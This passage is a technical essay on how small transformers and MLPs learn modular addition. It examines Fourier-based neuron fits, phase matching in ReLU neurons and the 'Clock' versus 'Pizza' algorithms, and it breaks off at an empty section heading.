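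Passing the 85% threshold confirms that a neuron works at one frequency, but is little evidence of whether it multiplies. A neuron that ignores b altogether can pass. Products make up four fifths of the variation in a neuron that squares its input, but that neuron fails because the formula leaves out the rest, which consists of waves at twice the frequency.

The drop in the score without the formula's four product terms would be more informative. We can calculate it for neuron 0 from the coefficients that Nanda and Lieberum published. Those coefficients multiply waves scaled to the same overall size, so their squares can be compared directly. The products account for 22% of the fitted variance and the single-input waves for 78%. For a zero-bias ReLU that receives two plain waves, the split is 23% to 77%.

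The close match suggests that neuron 0 contains about as much product as a ReLU would create. But this is only one neuron, and attention probably supplied some of its product.

### What the neuron-logit map reads

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the neuron-logit map's weights along the candidate answers c. For each frequency w, this gives two lists of 512 weights, with one weight per neuron in each list. One list determines how much of cos(wc) goes into the logits, and the other how much of sin(wc).

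A 113 × 512 matrix could need as many as 113 such lists, or directions, but ten are enough here: a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. The matrix built from these ten differs from the real one by less than 0.55%, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each cluster of neurons also contributes to the logits almost entirely at its own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 cluster contribute almost nothing except cos(wc) and sin(wc) at frequency 14.

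If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the sum of the neurons' outputs weighted by a cosine direction should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)), and the sum weighted by the matching sine direction should be a multiple of sin(w(a+b)). The table shows the two largest terms in each cosine sum and how well the cosine and sine sums match these predictions.

| Frequency k | Largest terms in the cosine reading | Variance explained by cos(w(a+b)) | Sine reading: variance explained by sin(w(a+b)) |
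|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb) | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb) | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8cos(wa)cos(wb) − 44.8sin(wa)sin(wb) | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 68.5sin(wa)sin(wb) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5cos(wa)cos(wb) − 65.5sin(wa)sin(wb) | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The two products in each row have coefficients of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so their difference terms almost cancel. At frequency 52, where the coefficients differ most in size, the remaining difference term is 4% as large as the sum term. In a single ReLU neuron that receives plain waves, the sum and difference terms would be equal in size. The weighted sums over many neurons contain very little of the difference terms or of the single-input waves.

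This is a better test than the neuron fits, because the ten directions come from the weights alone and nobody chose them to match a + b. But with such a map, the logits at each frequency have the form A cos(wc) + B sin(wc), where A and B are the two readings. For the logits to peak at the right answer, the point (A, B) has to lie at roughly the angle w(a+b). *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* similarly objects that the readout shows that the sum exists by the end of the network, which the network's good performance already implied, but not how the network computes it.

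The distance of (A, B) from the origin could vary with the inputs even when the angle stays the same. In an alternative algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza, this distance is proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the readings shrink for some pairs and vanish for others. The plain wave cos(w(a+b)) would still explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance of such a reading.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same figure for artificial logits, with the Clock and Pizza formulas each explaining 0.81 of the variance of the other's logits. The paper concludes that explained variance alone cannot distinguish Clock from Pizza, so it fits both formulas together and measures how much more variance the second explains. The mainline model's lowest score, 93.2%, is well above 81%, so the model is very unlikely to use only the Pizza method, though it could use a mixture of the two.

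The results are similar in the four other training runs of the mainline setup. Across 30 directions, the predicted waves explain between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance. Removing the key frequencies from these networks' logits makes their performance worse than random guessing, and removing everything else improves it.

Results for 27 further networks are more mixed. Nanda and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the number of layers, the modulus and the regularisation, and the average variance explained by the predicted waves ranged from 65.0% to 98.9%. The average was below 81% in one two-layer transformer and in all three networks trained with 20% dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the neurons at each training step. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the readings matched well, at 94.1%, but the predicted cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance of the logits.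 Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalised under weight decay uses some variation of the algorithm, which leaves room for differences between the networks.

### Replacing and removing parts of the output

A formula can explain most of a neuron's variance and still miss the part the network relies on. Nanda and colleagues checked for this by changing the neurons' outputs and measuring the loss on unseen pairs. For comparison, guessing gives a loss of about 4.7.

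| Change to the neurons' outputs | Test loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% higher |
| Keep only the sum terms at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 77% lower |
| Keep only the part along the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% lower |
| Remove the part along the ten directions | 5.27 | Worse than guessing |

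Replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials has no effect on accuracy. Accuracy evidently does not depend on what the polynomials leave out, such as the waves at twice the frequency that a ReLU creates. The 93% fit alone could not show this, because the other 7% could have included something important.

But each polynomial is a smoothed copy of the outputs it replaces. Its coefficients come from the neuron's outputs on all inputs, including the unseen pairs on which Nanda and colleagues then measured the loss. The procedure doesn't use the weights that feed the neuron, so the result would be the same whether attention made the products, the ReLU made them, or each neuron looked up its 12,769 outputs in a stored table.

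The test also leaves the 79 always-firing neurons unchanged, so they could be supplying the products. When Balcells removed them and kept only the polynomial part of the other 433, the loss over all pairs rose more than fivefold, from 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the 79 neurons do help. But a single wrong answer would have raised the average loss to at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the network must still have answered every pair correctly. The polynomial part of the other 433 neurons therefore contains all the products the network needs for correct answers.

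Keeping only the sum terms looks like a far more demanding test, because in a zero-bias ReLU neuron it would discard about 89% of the variance, including all of the single-input waves. Still, the loss falls by 77%, which Nanda and colleagues take as validation that the network calculates its logits from the trigonometric identities.

However, this test shows less about the neurons than it seems to. Because the neuron-logit map is linear, discarding the other terms from every neuron before applying the map has the same effect as discarding them from the logits afterwards, apart from the small contribution of the path around the MLP. Balcells runs the test on the logits. The fall in loss therefore shows that the other terms in the logits are noise, but not how the network spreads the sum terms over its neurons.

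Other tests on the logits support this. A weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance of the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowers the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues follow training with restricted and excluded loss, which also test which frequencies matter by keeping or removing them in the logits.

The last two rows of the table mainly confirm a property of the neuron-logit map, whose weights already show that it reads almost nothing outside the ten directions. The model was bound to fail without those directions, because removing them removes nearly everything the neurons can pass to the output. Keeping only those directions could hardly do much harm. The 50% drop also shows that the small remainder of the map was slightly damaging performance. Any layer that produced the same ten readings would pass both tests, however it computed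 them.

Balcells's version of the cluster analysis shows more clearly how much each frequency's cluster contributes. Removing one cluster at a time raised the loss to 0.0002 for frequency 14, 0.0005 for 35, 0.002 for 41, 0.005 for 42 and 0.024 for 52. Every cluster contributes, but the network still performs fairly well when any one of them is removed.

All of these changes come after the ReLU. For the part of the network before it, Nanda and colleagues showed that the embedding contains waves at only six frequencies: the five key frequencies and frequency 31, which the neurons do not use. They also fitted the attention heads. So there is good evidence for what enters the MLP, and very good evidence for which parts of its output the rest of the network uses.

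The 2023 paper does not compare the product term in each neuron's actual output with the one predicted from its pre-activation. To make that prediction, one could take the neuron's bias and the waves in its pre-activation and calculate the product term that a ReLU would create from them. The zero-bias expansion gives the expected coefficient in the simplest case.

### Is the MLP still a black box?

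In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) criticize this gap. They credit the earlier paper with finding simple descriptions of the MLP's input and output, but write that these "do not tell us how the MLP layer processes the input features". Lawrence Chan co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from the original team.

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation of a layer by how much computation someone needs to check the layer's behaviour on every input. Without an explanation, one must run the layer on each input. For the mainline model, that takes about 12,769 × 512 × 128 ≈ 840 million multiplications for the neurons' input weights alone. With a good explanation, the number of steps should be close to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 78,000 here.

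By this standard, an explanation that relies on running every input gives "zero understanding" of how the MLP works internally. The neuron polynomials are explanations of this kind, since Nanda and colleagues obtained them by running every input. They also don't shorten the description of a neuron. Five numbers, the bias and four wave coefficients, fully describe a ReLU neuron that receives plain waves at one frequency, while the polynomial takes nine and is less accurate.

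Yip and colleagues care about this because an explanation that leaves the layer's weights unexplained is little help in detecting anomalous behaviour or guaranteeing worst-case performance. For networks with constant attention, they prove an error bound that meets their standard.

The standard is harsh for a network with so few inputs. Checking all 12,769 pairs is quick and leaves no case untested, and the results are informative. The outputs contain the predicted waves, and the map that reads them is linear, has ten directions known from the weights, and discards nearly everything else. These facts hold however the neurons produce their products, and they are enough to support the claim that the network adds by rotation. Yip and colleagues are right that the map from the MLP's input to its output remained unexplained, but "zero understanding" understates what was learned from the readout.

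Nanda and Lieberum were also fairly open about the gap. They write in their 2022 post that one can observe the product terms directly in the neurons' values, but they call the details of the multiplication convoluted and explain why in a footnote. ReLU is simple for one input pair at a time, but the algorithm is simple only in terms of waves, each of which spans all the inputs. Following the ReLU in the Fourier basis means converting the waves back into ordinary values, applying the ReLU to each, and converting the results into waves again.

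In a later review of the work, Nanda wrote that even this model "has some details we didn't fully understand", but still counted it as rigorous and successfully reverse-engineered. Both statements seem fair if the second is about the algorithm.

Some later accounts left out this distinction. Balcells learned the analysis from ARENA, a training course whose materials include a rough argument that ReLU produces a product term. According to Balcells, the materials describe the argument as "handwavey". Balcells accepted the step without fully following the argument.

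*The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 workshop paper, still describes the algorithm for modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered". It also applies the 85% threshold to a transformer that multiplies numbers modulo 113. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. When the inputs are ordered by exponent, 496 of the 512 neurons have more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none when the inputs are in numerical order.

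That contrast is convincing evidence for the paper's main claim, that the network works with waves in the exponents. But a ReLU neuron could pass the threshold in the new order without multiplying anything, just as it could for addition. The paper lists applying trigonometric identities in the MLP as a step of the algorithm, and its evidence for this step is the neurons' single frequencies and the diagonal stripes in plots of their outputs. It does not compare the neurons' inputs with their outputs.

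## How many neurons together isolate the sum

Trigonometry can connect the waves entering the MLP to the readings leaving it, but only when many neurons are added together. The sum term makes up only about 11% of the variance of a zero-bias ReLU neuron, and trained neurons barely exceed that share. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports that in networks of 512 ReLU neurons learning addition modulo 31, the share of the neurons' variance that depends only on a + b rises from about 2% to just 12%, while accuracy on unseen pairs climbs from zero to above 90%.

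*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself may not even settle on one frequency. The output weights isolate the sum by combining a cluster of neurons.

### How the output weights select the sum term

A neuron with matched phases computes ReLU(cos x + cos y), where x = wa + φ_a and y = wb + φ_b, and adds its output, weighted by cos(wc + φ_a + φ_b), to the logit of each candidate answer c. As c varies, these weights form a wave with the same frequency as the two input waves and a phase equal to the sum of theirs.

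Multiplying two waves gives two new ones, whose phases are the difference and the sum of the original phases. For the sum term this gives

cos(x+y)cos(wc+φ_a+φ_b) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ_a + 2φ_b)

The term cos(w(a+b−c)) is the score the algorithm needs, and it does not depend on the neuron's phases, so every neuron at this frequency adds the same wave to the logits. The other wave still depends on the phases, so it is shifted differently for each neuron and averages out over a large enough cluster.

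The table applies the same rule to the other large parts of a ReLU neuron's output.

| Part of the neuron's output | Phases after multiplying by the output weight | The same, if φ_a = φ_b = φ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | φ_a + φ_b | 2φ |
| cos x | φ_b and 2φ_a + φ_b | φ and 3φ |
| cos y | φ_a and φ_a + 2φ_b | φ and 3φ |
| Difference term, cos(x−y) | 2φ_a and 2φ_b | 2φ and 2φ |
| Sum term, cos(x+y) | **none** and 2φ_a + 2φ_b | **none** and 4φ |
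| cos 2x | φ_a − φ_b and 3φ_a + φ_b | **none** and 4φ |
| cos 2y | φ_a − φ_b and φ_a + 3φ_b | **none** and 4φ |

(Signs are left out, because φ and −φ average out equally well.)

A neuron produces the sum and difference terms in equal amounts, and the output phase determines which one remains. An output phase of φ_a − φ_b would keep the difference term, which a network needs for subtraction. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that the output phase is approximately φ_a + φ_b in networks trained on modular addition and φ_a − φ_b in networks trained on modular subtraction. This holds for both ReLU and quadratic activations, with larger deviations when more of the training labels are wrong.

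The match only has to be approximate. If the output phases are off by an angle ε, equally often in each direction, the amplitude of the useful wave is multiplied by cos ε. An error of 30 degrees reduces it by only 13%.

### The average over independent phases

Suppose first that φ_a and φ_b are independent and uniform over the whole circle. Then x and y are also independent and uniform, whatever a and b are. Let d = w(c−a−b), so the output weight is cos(x+y+d).

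1. The expansion of ReLU(cos x + cos y) contains (16/(3π²))cos x cos y, and therefore (8/(3π²))cos(x+y).
2. The average of cos(x+y)cos(x+y+d) is ½cos d.
3. Every other wave in the expansion averages to zero when multiplied by cos(x+y+d).

The average contribution of a neuron to the logit of c is therefore

(4/(3π²))cos(w(a+b−c)) ≈ 0.135cos(w(a+b−c))

This result is exact because step 3 covers the smaller terms of the expansion as well as the linear terms and the difference term. Swaroop (2026, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*) and Wang and colleagues derive it by direct integration.

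### The average over equal phases

Now let φ_a = φ_b = φ, with φ uniform over the circle. Let s = w(a+b)/2 + φ and t = w(a−b)/2. The neuron's input is 2cos s cos t and its output weight is cos(2s+d). As φ goes round the circle, so does s, but t stays fixed.

1. Split the ReLU into its two halves: ReLU(2cos s cos t) = cos s cos t + |cos s|·|cos t|.
2. The linear half vanishes, because cos s cos(2s+d) averages to zero.
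3. The series for |cos s| contains (4/(3π))cos 2s, and the average of cos 2s cos(2s+d) is ½cos d. All its other waves average to zero.

This leaves

(2/(3π))|cos(w(a−b)/2)|cos(w(a+b−c)) ≈ 0.212|cos(w(a−b)/2)|cos(w(a+b−c))

The logits still peak at the right answer, but the height of the peak depends on a − b. For p = 113, the height falls to 1.4% of its maximum when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. In Zhong and colleagues' terms, independent phases produce Clock logits and equal phases produce Pizza logits.

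The leftover dependence comes from the waves at twice the frequency, such as cos 2x, since the difference term cancels in both cases. With equal phases, cos 2x has the phase 2φ, the same as the output weight, so the phases cancel and leave a multiple of cos(w(2a−c)). Similarly, cos 2y leaves the same multiple of cos(w(2b−c)), and their sum is a multiple of cos(w(a−b))cos(w(a+b−c)). Higher waves add the rest of the series for |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. With independent phases, cos 2x has the phase 2φ_a while the output weight has φ_a + φ_b, so the resulting term keeps a phase of φ_a − φ_b and averages out across neurons.

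If φ_a exceeds φ_b by the same offset δ in every neuron, the equal-phase formula still holds, but with |cos((w(a−b)+δ)/2)| as its factor. Averaging this factor over all offsets gives 2/π, which turns 2/(3π) into 4/(3π²). A few different offsets are enough to keep the peak large for every a−b. If half of the neurons have an offset of zero and the other half an offset of half a turn, the peak never falls below 71% of its maximum. With four evenly spaced offsets, it never falls below 92%.

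The double-frequency waves are also why two wrong answers get raised scores in the idealised network of He and colleagues, which uses every frequency and has equal phases. Adding cos(w(2a−c)) over all frequencies produces a peak at c = 2a, and adding cos(w(2b−c)) produces one at c = 2b. In their network, which squares its inputs, these peaks are half as high as the one at the right answer. For ReLU, the same calculation gives peaks a third as high as the one at the right answer.

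### Five neurons are enough

A real cluster has a finite number of neurons, so it only approximates an average over all phases. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the MLP as doing numerical integration, which approximates an integral from a finite set of sample points. With equal, evenly spaced phases, five is the smallest number of neurons that cancels all the waves whose phases appear in the last column of the table (φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ). Three neurons would fail to cancel the waves with phase 3φ, because 3φ is then a whole number of turns for every neuron, and four would fail with 4φ for the same reason.

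Pearce and colleagues found the same number by training a small network for p = 67. They gave it the cosine and sine of each input and trained only the remaining 20 parameters. With five ReLU neurons, it reached perfect accuracy. The neurons' input phases were almost evenly spaced around the circle, and their output phases turned twice as fast, as matching requires when φ_a = φ_b.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, five neurons with phases of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees have outputs of about 0, 0.17, 1.23, 0.59 and 0. The strongest neuron's output wave peaks at c = 1.4, and those of the two weaker ones peak at 4.2 and 5.6. Although these peaks are far apart, the weighted sum of the waves gives the candidates 0 to 6 logits of about 0.43, 0.66, 0.40, −0.16, −0.60, −0.59 and −0.13, so the right answer, 1, has the highest logit. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

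Pearce and colleagues point out that the five-neuron construction is exact with x² but not with ReLU. With ReLU, the peak of the logits is never more than about 1.5 degrees from the right answer. For p = 67, neighbouring answers are 5.4 degrees apart, so the right answer always has the highest logit.

Using six evenly spaced neurons instead of five increases the error to almost 9 degrees. Six evenly spaced phases form three pairs of opposites. The absolute-value part of ReLU gives the same output for opposite phases, and their doubled output phases are also equal, so the six neurons sample only three different directions, compared with five directions for five neurons.

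### Matched phases in trained networks

The 2023 post that treated neurons as peak detectors looked for matched phases in an MLP with 100 ReLU neurons, trained on 80% of the pairs for p = 113. The network has separate input weights for a and b and reaches near-perfect accuracy. Each neuron's two sets of input weights fit cosines of the same frequency and size, but usually with different phases. The post predicted that the output weights would also follow a cosine of that frequency, with a phase equal to the sum of the input phases, and the fitted values agree closely. The cancellation of phases in the sum term is a sounder reason to expect this pattern than the post's detector argument.

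The post also reports replacing the weights of individual neurons with the fitted cosines. Accuracy stayed above 80% with more than 90% of the neurons replaced. This tests the link between the two sides of the ReLU more directly than replacing neuron outputs with polynomials, because the substitute neurons must compute their outputs from the inputs. But accuracy was imperfect, so the cosines evidently miss something that this small network uses.

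Swaroop measured the match in larger networks with p = 97 and 256 ReLU neurons, trained from 15 random starting points. Most neurons have strongly periodic input weights, and removing the others changes accuracy by 0.0004 on average. In each periodic neuron, all three sets of weights always have the same frequency, and the correlation between the output phase and φ_a + φ_b across these neurons is 0.9986. Their biases are less than 2.5% of the typical weight amplitude, so the zero-bias formulas describe them fairly well.

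Tanh networks are an exception. Swaroop trained three, and they reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, although Wang and colleagues found that theirs generalised very poorly. In Swaroop's networks, some neurons have the expected output phase, φ_a + φ_b, and others are half a turn away from it. The curvature of tanh could explain the opposite phases. Tanh bends upwards at negative inputs and downwards at positive ones, so a neuron's bias determines the sign of its product term. Where that sign is negative, the output wave has to be shifted by half a turn for the neuron to support the right answer.

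Cancellation also requires the phases to be well spread. He and colleagues checked this in their ReLU network for p = 23, where a and b share their input weights. Within each frequency, the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ are all close to zero, as the last column of the table requires. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks that square their inputs, training from a random start leads to both matched and uniformly spread phases.

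### Why some networks have equal phases

If the architecture uses the same input weights for a and b, each neuron applies the same wave to both, so φ_a and φ_b must be equal. They can differ if a and b have separate weights.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the two arrangements in networks with p = 59, some of which add the embeddings of a and b before the MLP while others concatenate them. They prove that with equal phases, every pre-activation at a given frequency w is a combination of the same two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, both quantities are zero, so the neurons at that frequency receive no signal. With independent phases, the pre-activations depend on four quantities, the cosine and sine of each input, which cannot all be zero at once.

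The trained networks fit this well. In a cluster from a network that adds the embeddings, two directions account for more than 99% of the variance of the pre-activations, while in a cluster from a network that concatenates them, four directions account for about 25% each. Across hundreds of networks, neurons in those that add the embeddings respond most strongly to pairs with a close to b, as equal phases would imply. Transformers behave much like these networks, with a slightly wider spread, whether or not their attention is trainable.

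This makes sense because a transformer passes a and b through the same embedding and value matrices. But it raises a problem for the mainline model. If the model's ReLUs received only plain waves with equal phases, cos(w(a+b)) would explain about 81% of the variance of its readings, as in the Pizza. It actually explains 93% at frequency 14 and 97% at frequency 41, the two frequencies without an attention head.

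Heads 1 and 3, which carry both frequencies and have nearly opposite attention weights, may be responsible. Suppose a neuron reads the frequency-14 wave equally strongly from both heads, with phase φ₁ from head 1 and phase φ₃ from head 3. When head 1 attends more to a, head 3 attends more to b, so the wave in a arrives with a phase closer to φ₁ and the wave in b with a phase closer to φ₃. The two phases shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum is always φ₁ + φ₃. A fixed output phase can therefore match the sum for every pair, while the changing gap between the phases weakens the dependence on a − b. If this calculation is right, the two heads help isolate the sum as well as making the waves larger, but confirming it would require measuring φ₁ and φ₃ in the mainline model's neurons.

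### How many random neurons it takes

Matched phases are enough for modular addition even if nothing else about the neurons is chosen carefully. The 2023 post describes untrained networks for p = 113 in which each neuron has a random frequency and random input phases, and its output phase is the sum of its input phases. Accuracy was above 95% with 256 neurons and perfect with 512. Swaroop's version is a cleaner test of the formula because it draws phases from the whole circle, while the post used only half. The table gives the accuracy of Swaroop's untrained ReLU networks for p = 97, averaged over 40 random draws.

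| Neurons | Cosine input weights | Square-wave input weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.2% | 19.4% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100.00% |

These networks need hundreds of neurons because each neuron is noisy. With cosine weights, a neuron adds 0.135 to the right answer's logit on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.48. The useful part grows in proportion to the number of neurons and the noise only with its square root, so with enough neurons the useful part exceeds the noise.

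Trained networks need fewer neurons than random ones. Swaroop's trained networks reach high accuracy with 96 neurons, while random cosine neurons reach only 58.5% at that width. In the mainline model's smallest cluster, which has 44 neurons, the expected wave explains 93% of the variance of a reading, compared with about 72% if the phases were independent and random. Training evidently arranges the phases or adjusts the weights so that the unwanted terms cancel more completely.

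Swaroop proves that the accuracy of the random construction becomes perfect as the number of neurons grows without limit. Wang and colleagues add a bound for finite widths. For any one pair of inputs, a network of N neurons with independent uniform phases gives the right answer with a probability of at least

1 − 2p·exp(−NΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²))(1 − cos(2π/p))

Δ is the smallest possible gap between the average contribution to the right answer and the average contribution to a wrong one. The probability tends to 1 for every odd prime p and any choice of nonzero frequencies.

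The bound is of little practical use. For p = 113, Δ is about 0.0002, and the formula guarantees nothing until the network has about 9 billion neurons. Most of the excess comes from covering every possible choice of frequencies, including the case where all neurons share one frequency and the best wrong answer scores almost as high as the correct one. If the neurons are spread evenly over all frequencies, the same argument gives a guarantee at about 21,000 neurons. That is still far more than the 512 that work in practice, but the proof shows that matched, independent phases are sufficient given enough neurons.

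### Square waves and a rebuilt network

The input weights in Swaroop's trained ReLU networks are closer to square waves than to cosines. They stay near one positive or one negative value and take intermediate values only where the sign changes. A neuron that adds two square waves of height 1 receives 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU turns this into 2 if both waves are positive and 0 otherwise. In effect, the neuron multiplies two bits exactly.

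The product of two square waves contains the product of the two underlying cosines and products of higher frequencies. The average contribution to the right answer rises to 2/π² ≈ 0.203. The noise rises by less, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves from 0.281 to 0.299. This small advantage is consistent with the higher accuracy of square input waves in the table, and Swaroop suggests that it is also why training favours square waves. With quadratic activations, where cosines give better accuracy, the trained weights are not square.

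Swaroop then used the phases to test how much of the algorithm a network contains before it works. For each neuron, the procedure keeps only one frequency and three phases (two for the input weights and one for the output weights). It then builds a new network from these, using ideal waves of equal size and no biases. Networks trained with 30% of their labels randomised score 0.40% on unseen pairs, which is worse than guessing, but the rebuilt networks score 95.8% with square input waves and 94.3% with cosines.

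The procedure also works on networks that have only just memorised clean training data. These networks get essentially no unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions get 85.2% right. With random weights, the procedure gets about 1 in 97 right, the rate expected from guessing, so the ideal waves alone do not produce the correct answers.

Much of the rebuilt network's accuracy, however, comes from the ideal waves. An untrained network of 256 neurons with random frequencies and perfectly matched phases already scores 98.5%. To score 95.8%, the rebuilt network therefore needs little from the original beyond output phases that roughly equal the sums of the input phases. Swaroop concludes that the delayed generalisation sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The phase relation was clearly present in networks that could not yet add, but their other weights masked it.

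## Clock and pizza networks

When a network's neurons have equal phases for a and b, its logits depend on a − b as well as on the answer. Constant attention forces the phases to be equal because every neuron then receives the two inputs added together. Zhong and colleagues compared a constant-attention network with an ordinary transformer and argued that the two add numbers by different algorithms. Both networks have one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, and both reach perfect accuracy at p = 59.

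They describe what the constant-attention network's MLP receives as the midpoint of two points on a circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies on the line at half the summed angle, w(a+b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. If the MLP doubles the angle, it gets w(a+b), which is the angle of the answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint is at 205.7 degrees and 0.62 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after a full turn, which is the angle of 1. The pair 0 + 1 has the same answer, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, at 25.7 degrees, which also doubles to 51.4.

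All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines divide the disc into 2p slices, and opposite slices belong to the same answer, hence the name Pizza.

### Doubling an angle with ReLU

Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values can do the doubling, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation is never off by more than 0.17, and cos 2t explains 99% of the variance of the left-hand side. If t = w(a+b)/2, the right-hand side is cos(w(a+b)). Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so four neurons produce the cosine. Four more, shifted by 45 degrees, produce the sine. The distance from the centre carries through both calculations as a factor, so the score for candidate c is

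|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

They also traced this calculation through the weights of a network with two ReLU layers and no attention. At one frequency, 44 neurons perform the calculation. For inputs (cos t, sin t), the weighted sum of their outputs is close to 8cos(2t + 2), a cosine of twice the input angle plus a fixed shift. The second ReLU layer was unnecessary, and removing it slightly lowered the loss.

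In this account, the Clock requires multiplication, while the Pizza requires only an absolute value and so doesn't have to form cos(wa)cos(wb) as a separate step. But a ReLU neuron that receives two plain waves, cos x and cos y, still outputs 0.54 cos x cos y among other terms, so angle doubling and multiplication are two descriptions of the same neurons. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| has an average of 2/π, so the pizza score is a clock score scaled by 2/π plus a remainder that varies with a − b.

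### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly a logit responds to the same small change in a's embedding and in b's. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The constant-attention network scores 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%.

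Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the right answer. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as in the Pizza. The two networks score 0.17 and 0.85. Pizza networks typically score between 0 and 0.4, and clock networks between 0.4 and 1. Zhong and colleagues go by distance irrelevance when the two measures conflict.

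Both measures have weaknesses. The neurons in a constant-attention network receive a and b almost entirely as a sum, so the network's gradients must be nearly equal whatever the neurons do with that sum. A perfect clock gives every right answer the same logit, which makes distance irrelevance zero divided by zero. In a real clock network, distance irrelevance therefore depends on how the network's imperfections are distributed.

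Fits to the logits are more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of the embedding at a time, enough for one circle of numbers, and ran the rest of the constant-attention network unchanged. For each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance of all the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

### Varying the attention rate

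To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two architectures. An attention rate of 1 keeps the ordinary attention weights, a rate of 0 replaces them with constant ones, and values in between interpolate. (Yip and colleagues state this scale the wrong way round.)

At a width of 128, networks change fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the attention rate rises. In wider networks, the change happens at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. They found similar transitions with GELU, with separate embeddings for a and b, and with an equals sign added to the input.

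The attention rate does not determine whether a network learns a clock or a pizza. One network with full attention and a width of 1,024, obtained after several tries, scored 0.156 for distance irrelevance and 99.5% for gradient symmetricity, which makes it a pizza by both measures. One ordinary transformer also showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later disappeared. Networks that concatenate the two embeddings and have no attention, however, generally had very high distance irrelevance, as clocks do. Clock-like logits evidently do not require attention to do the multiplication, and independent phases explain how ReLU neurons can produce them.

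Zhong and colleagues' main comparison covers only the 34% of successful one-layer transformers whose embeddings formed clean circles. Some of the excluded networks had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional loops. McCracken and colleagues later explained such shapes as plots of two principal components that belong to different frequencies, so many of the excluded networks may also use ordinary waves.

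### When a and b are nearly opposite

The pizza score is weakest when w(a−b) is close to π, because the midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. For p = 59, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| falls as low as 0.027. With one frequency, the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest by at most 0.0057, and by only 0.00015 for pairs with this lowest factor, a gap that any small error in the network can reverse.

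Other frequencies help because they place different pairs opposite each other. The constant-attention network's main frequencies are 3, 17 and 44. If a and b differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. For every possible difference, the three factors add up to at least 0.90, out of a maximum of 3.

The circle experiments show the same effect. With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy is 32.8% and drops to zero at certain values of a − b. With three, its accuracy is 91.4% in one part of the paper and 99.7% in another, perhaps because the first six principal components are not exactly the three main circles. The ordinary transformer reaches 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one does not depend on a − b.

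Zhong and colleagues noticed a second form of compensation. Each main circle has an "accompanying" circle in the embedding, with waves at twice the frequency, which contributes

−½(cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c))) = −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this becomes a full-height clock score exactly where the pizza score is zero. The formula explains about 97% of the variance of the logits from each accompanying circle. But removing all three circles lowered the trained network's accuracy only to 99.7%, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the circles play little part in its final predictions. They conjecture that the circles form early in training, compensating for the pizza score where it vanishes, and that weight decay then prunes them.

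### A pizza network with clock logits

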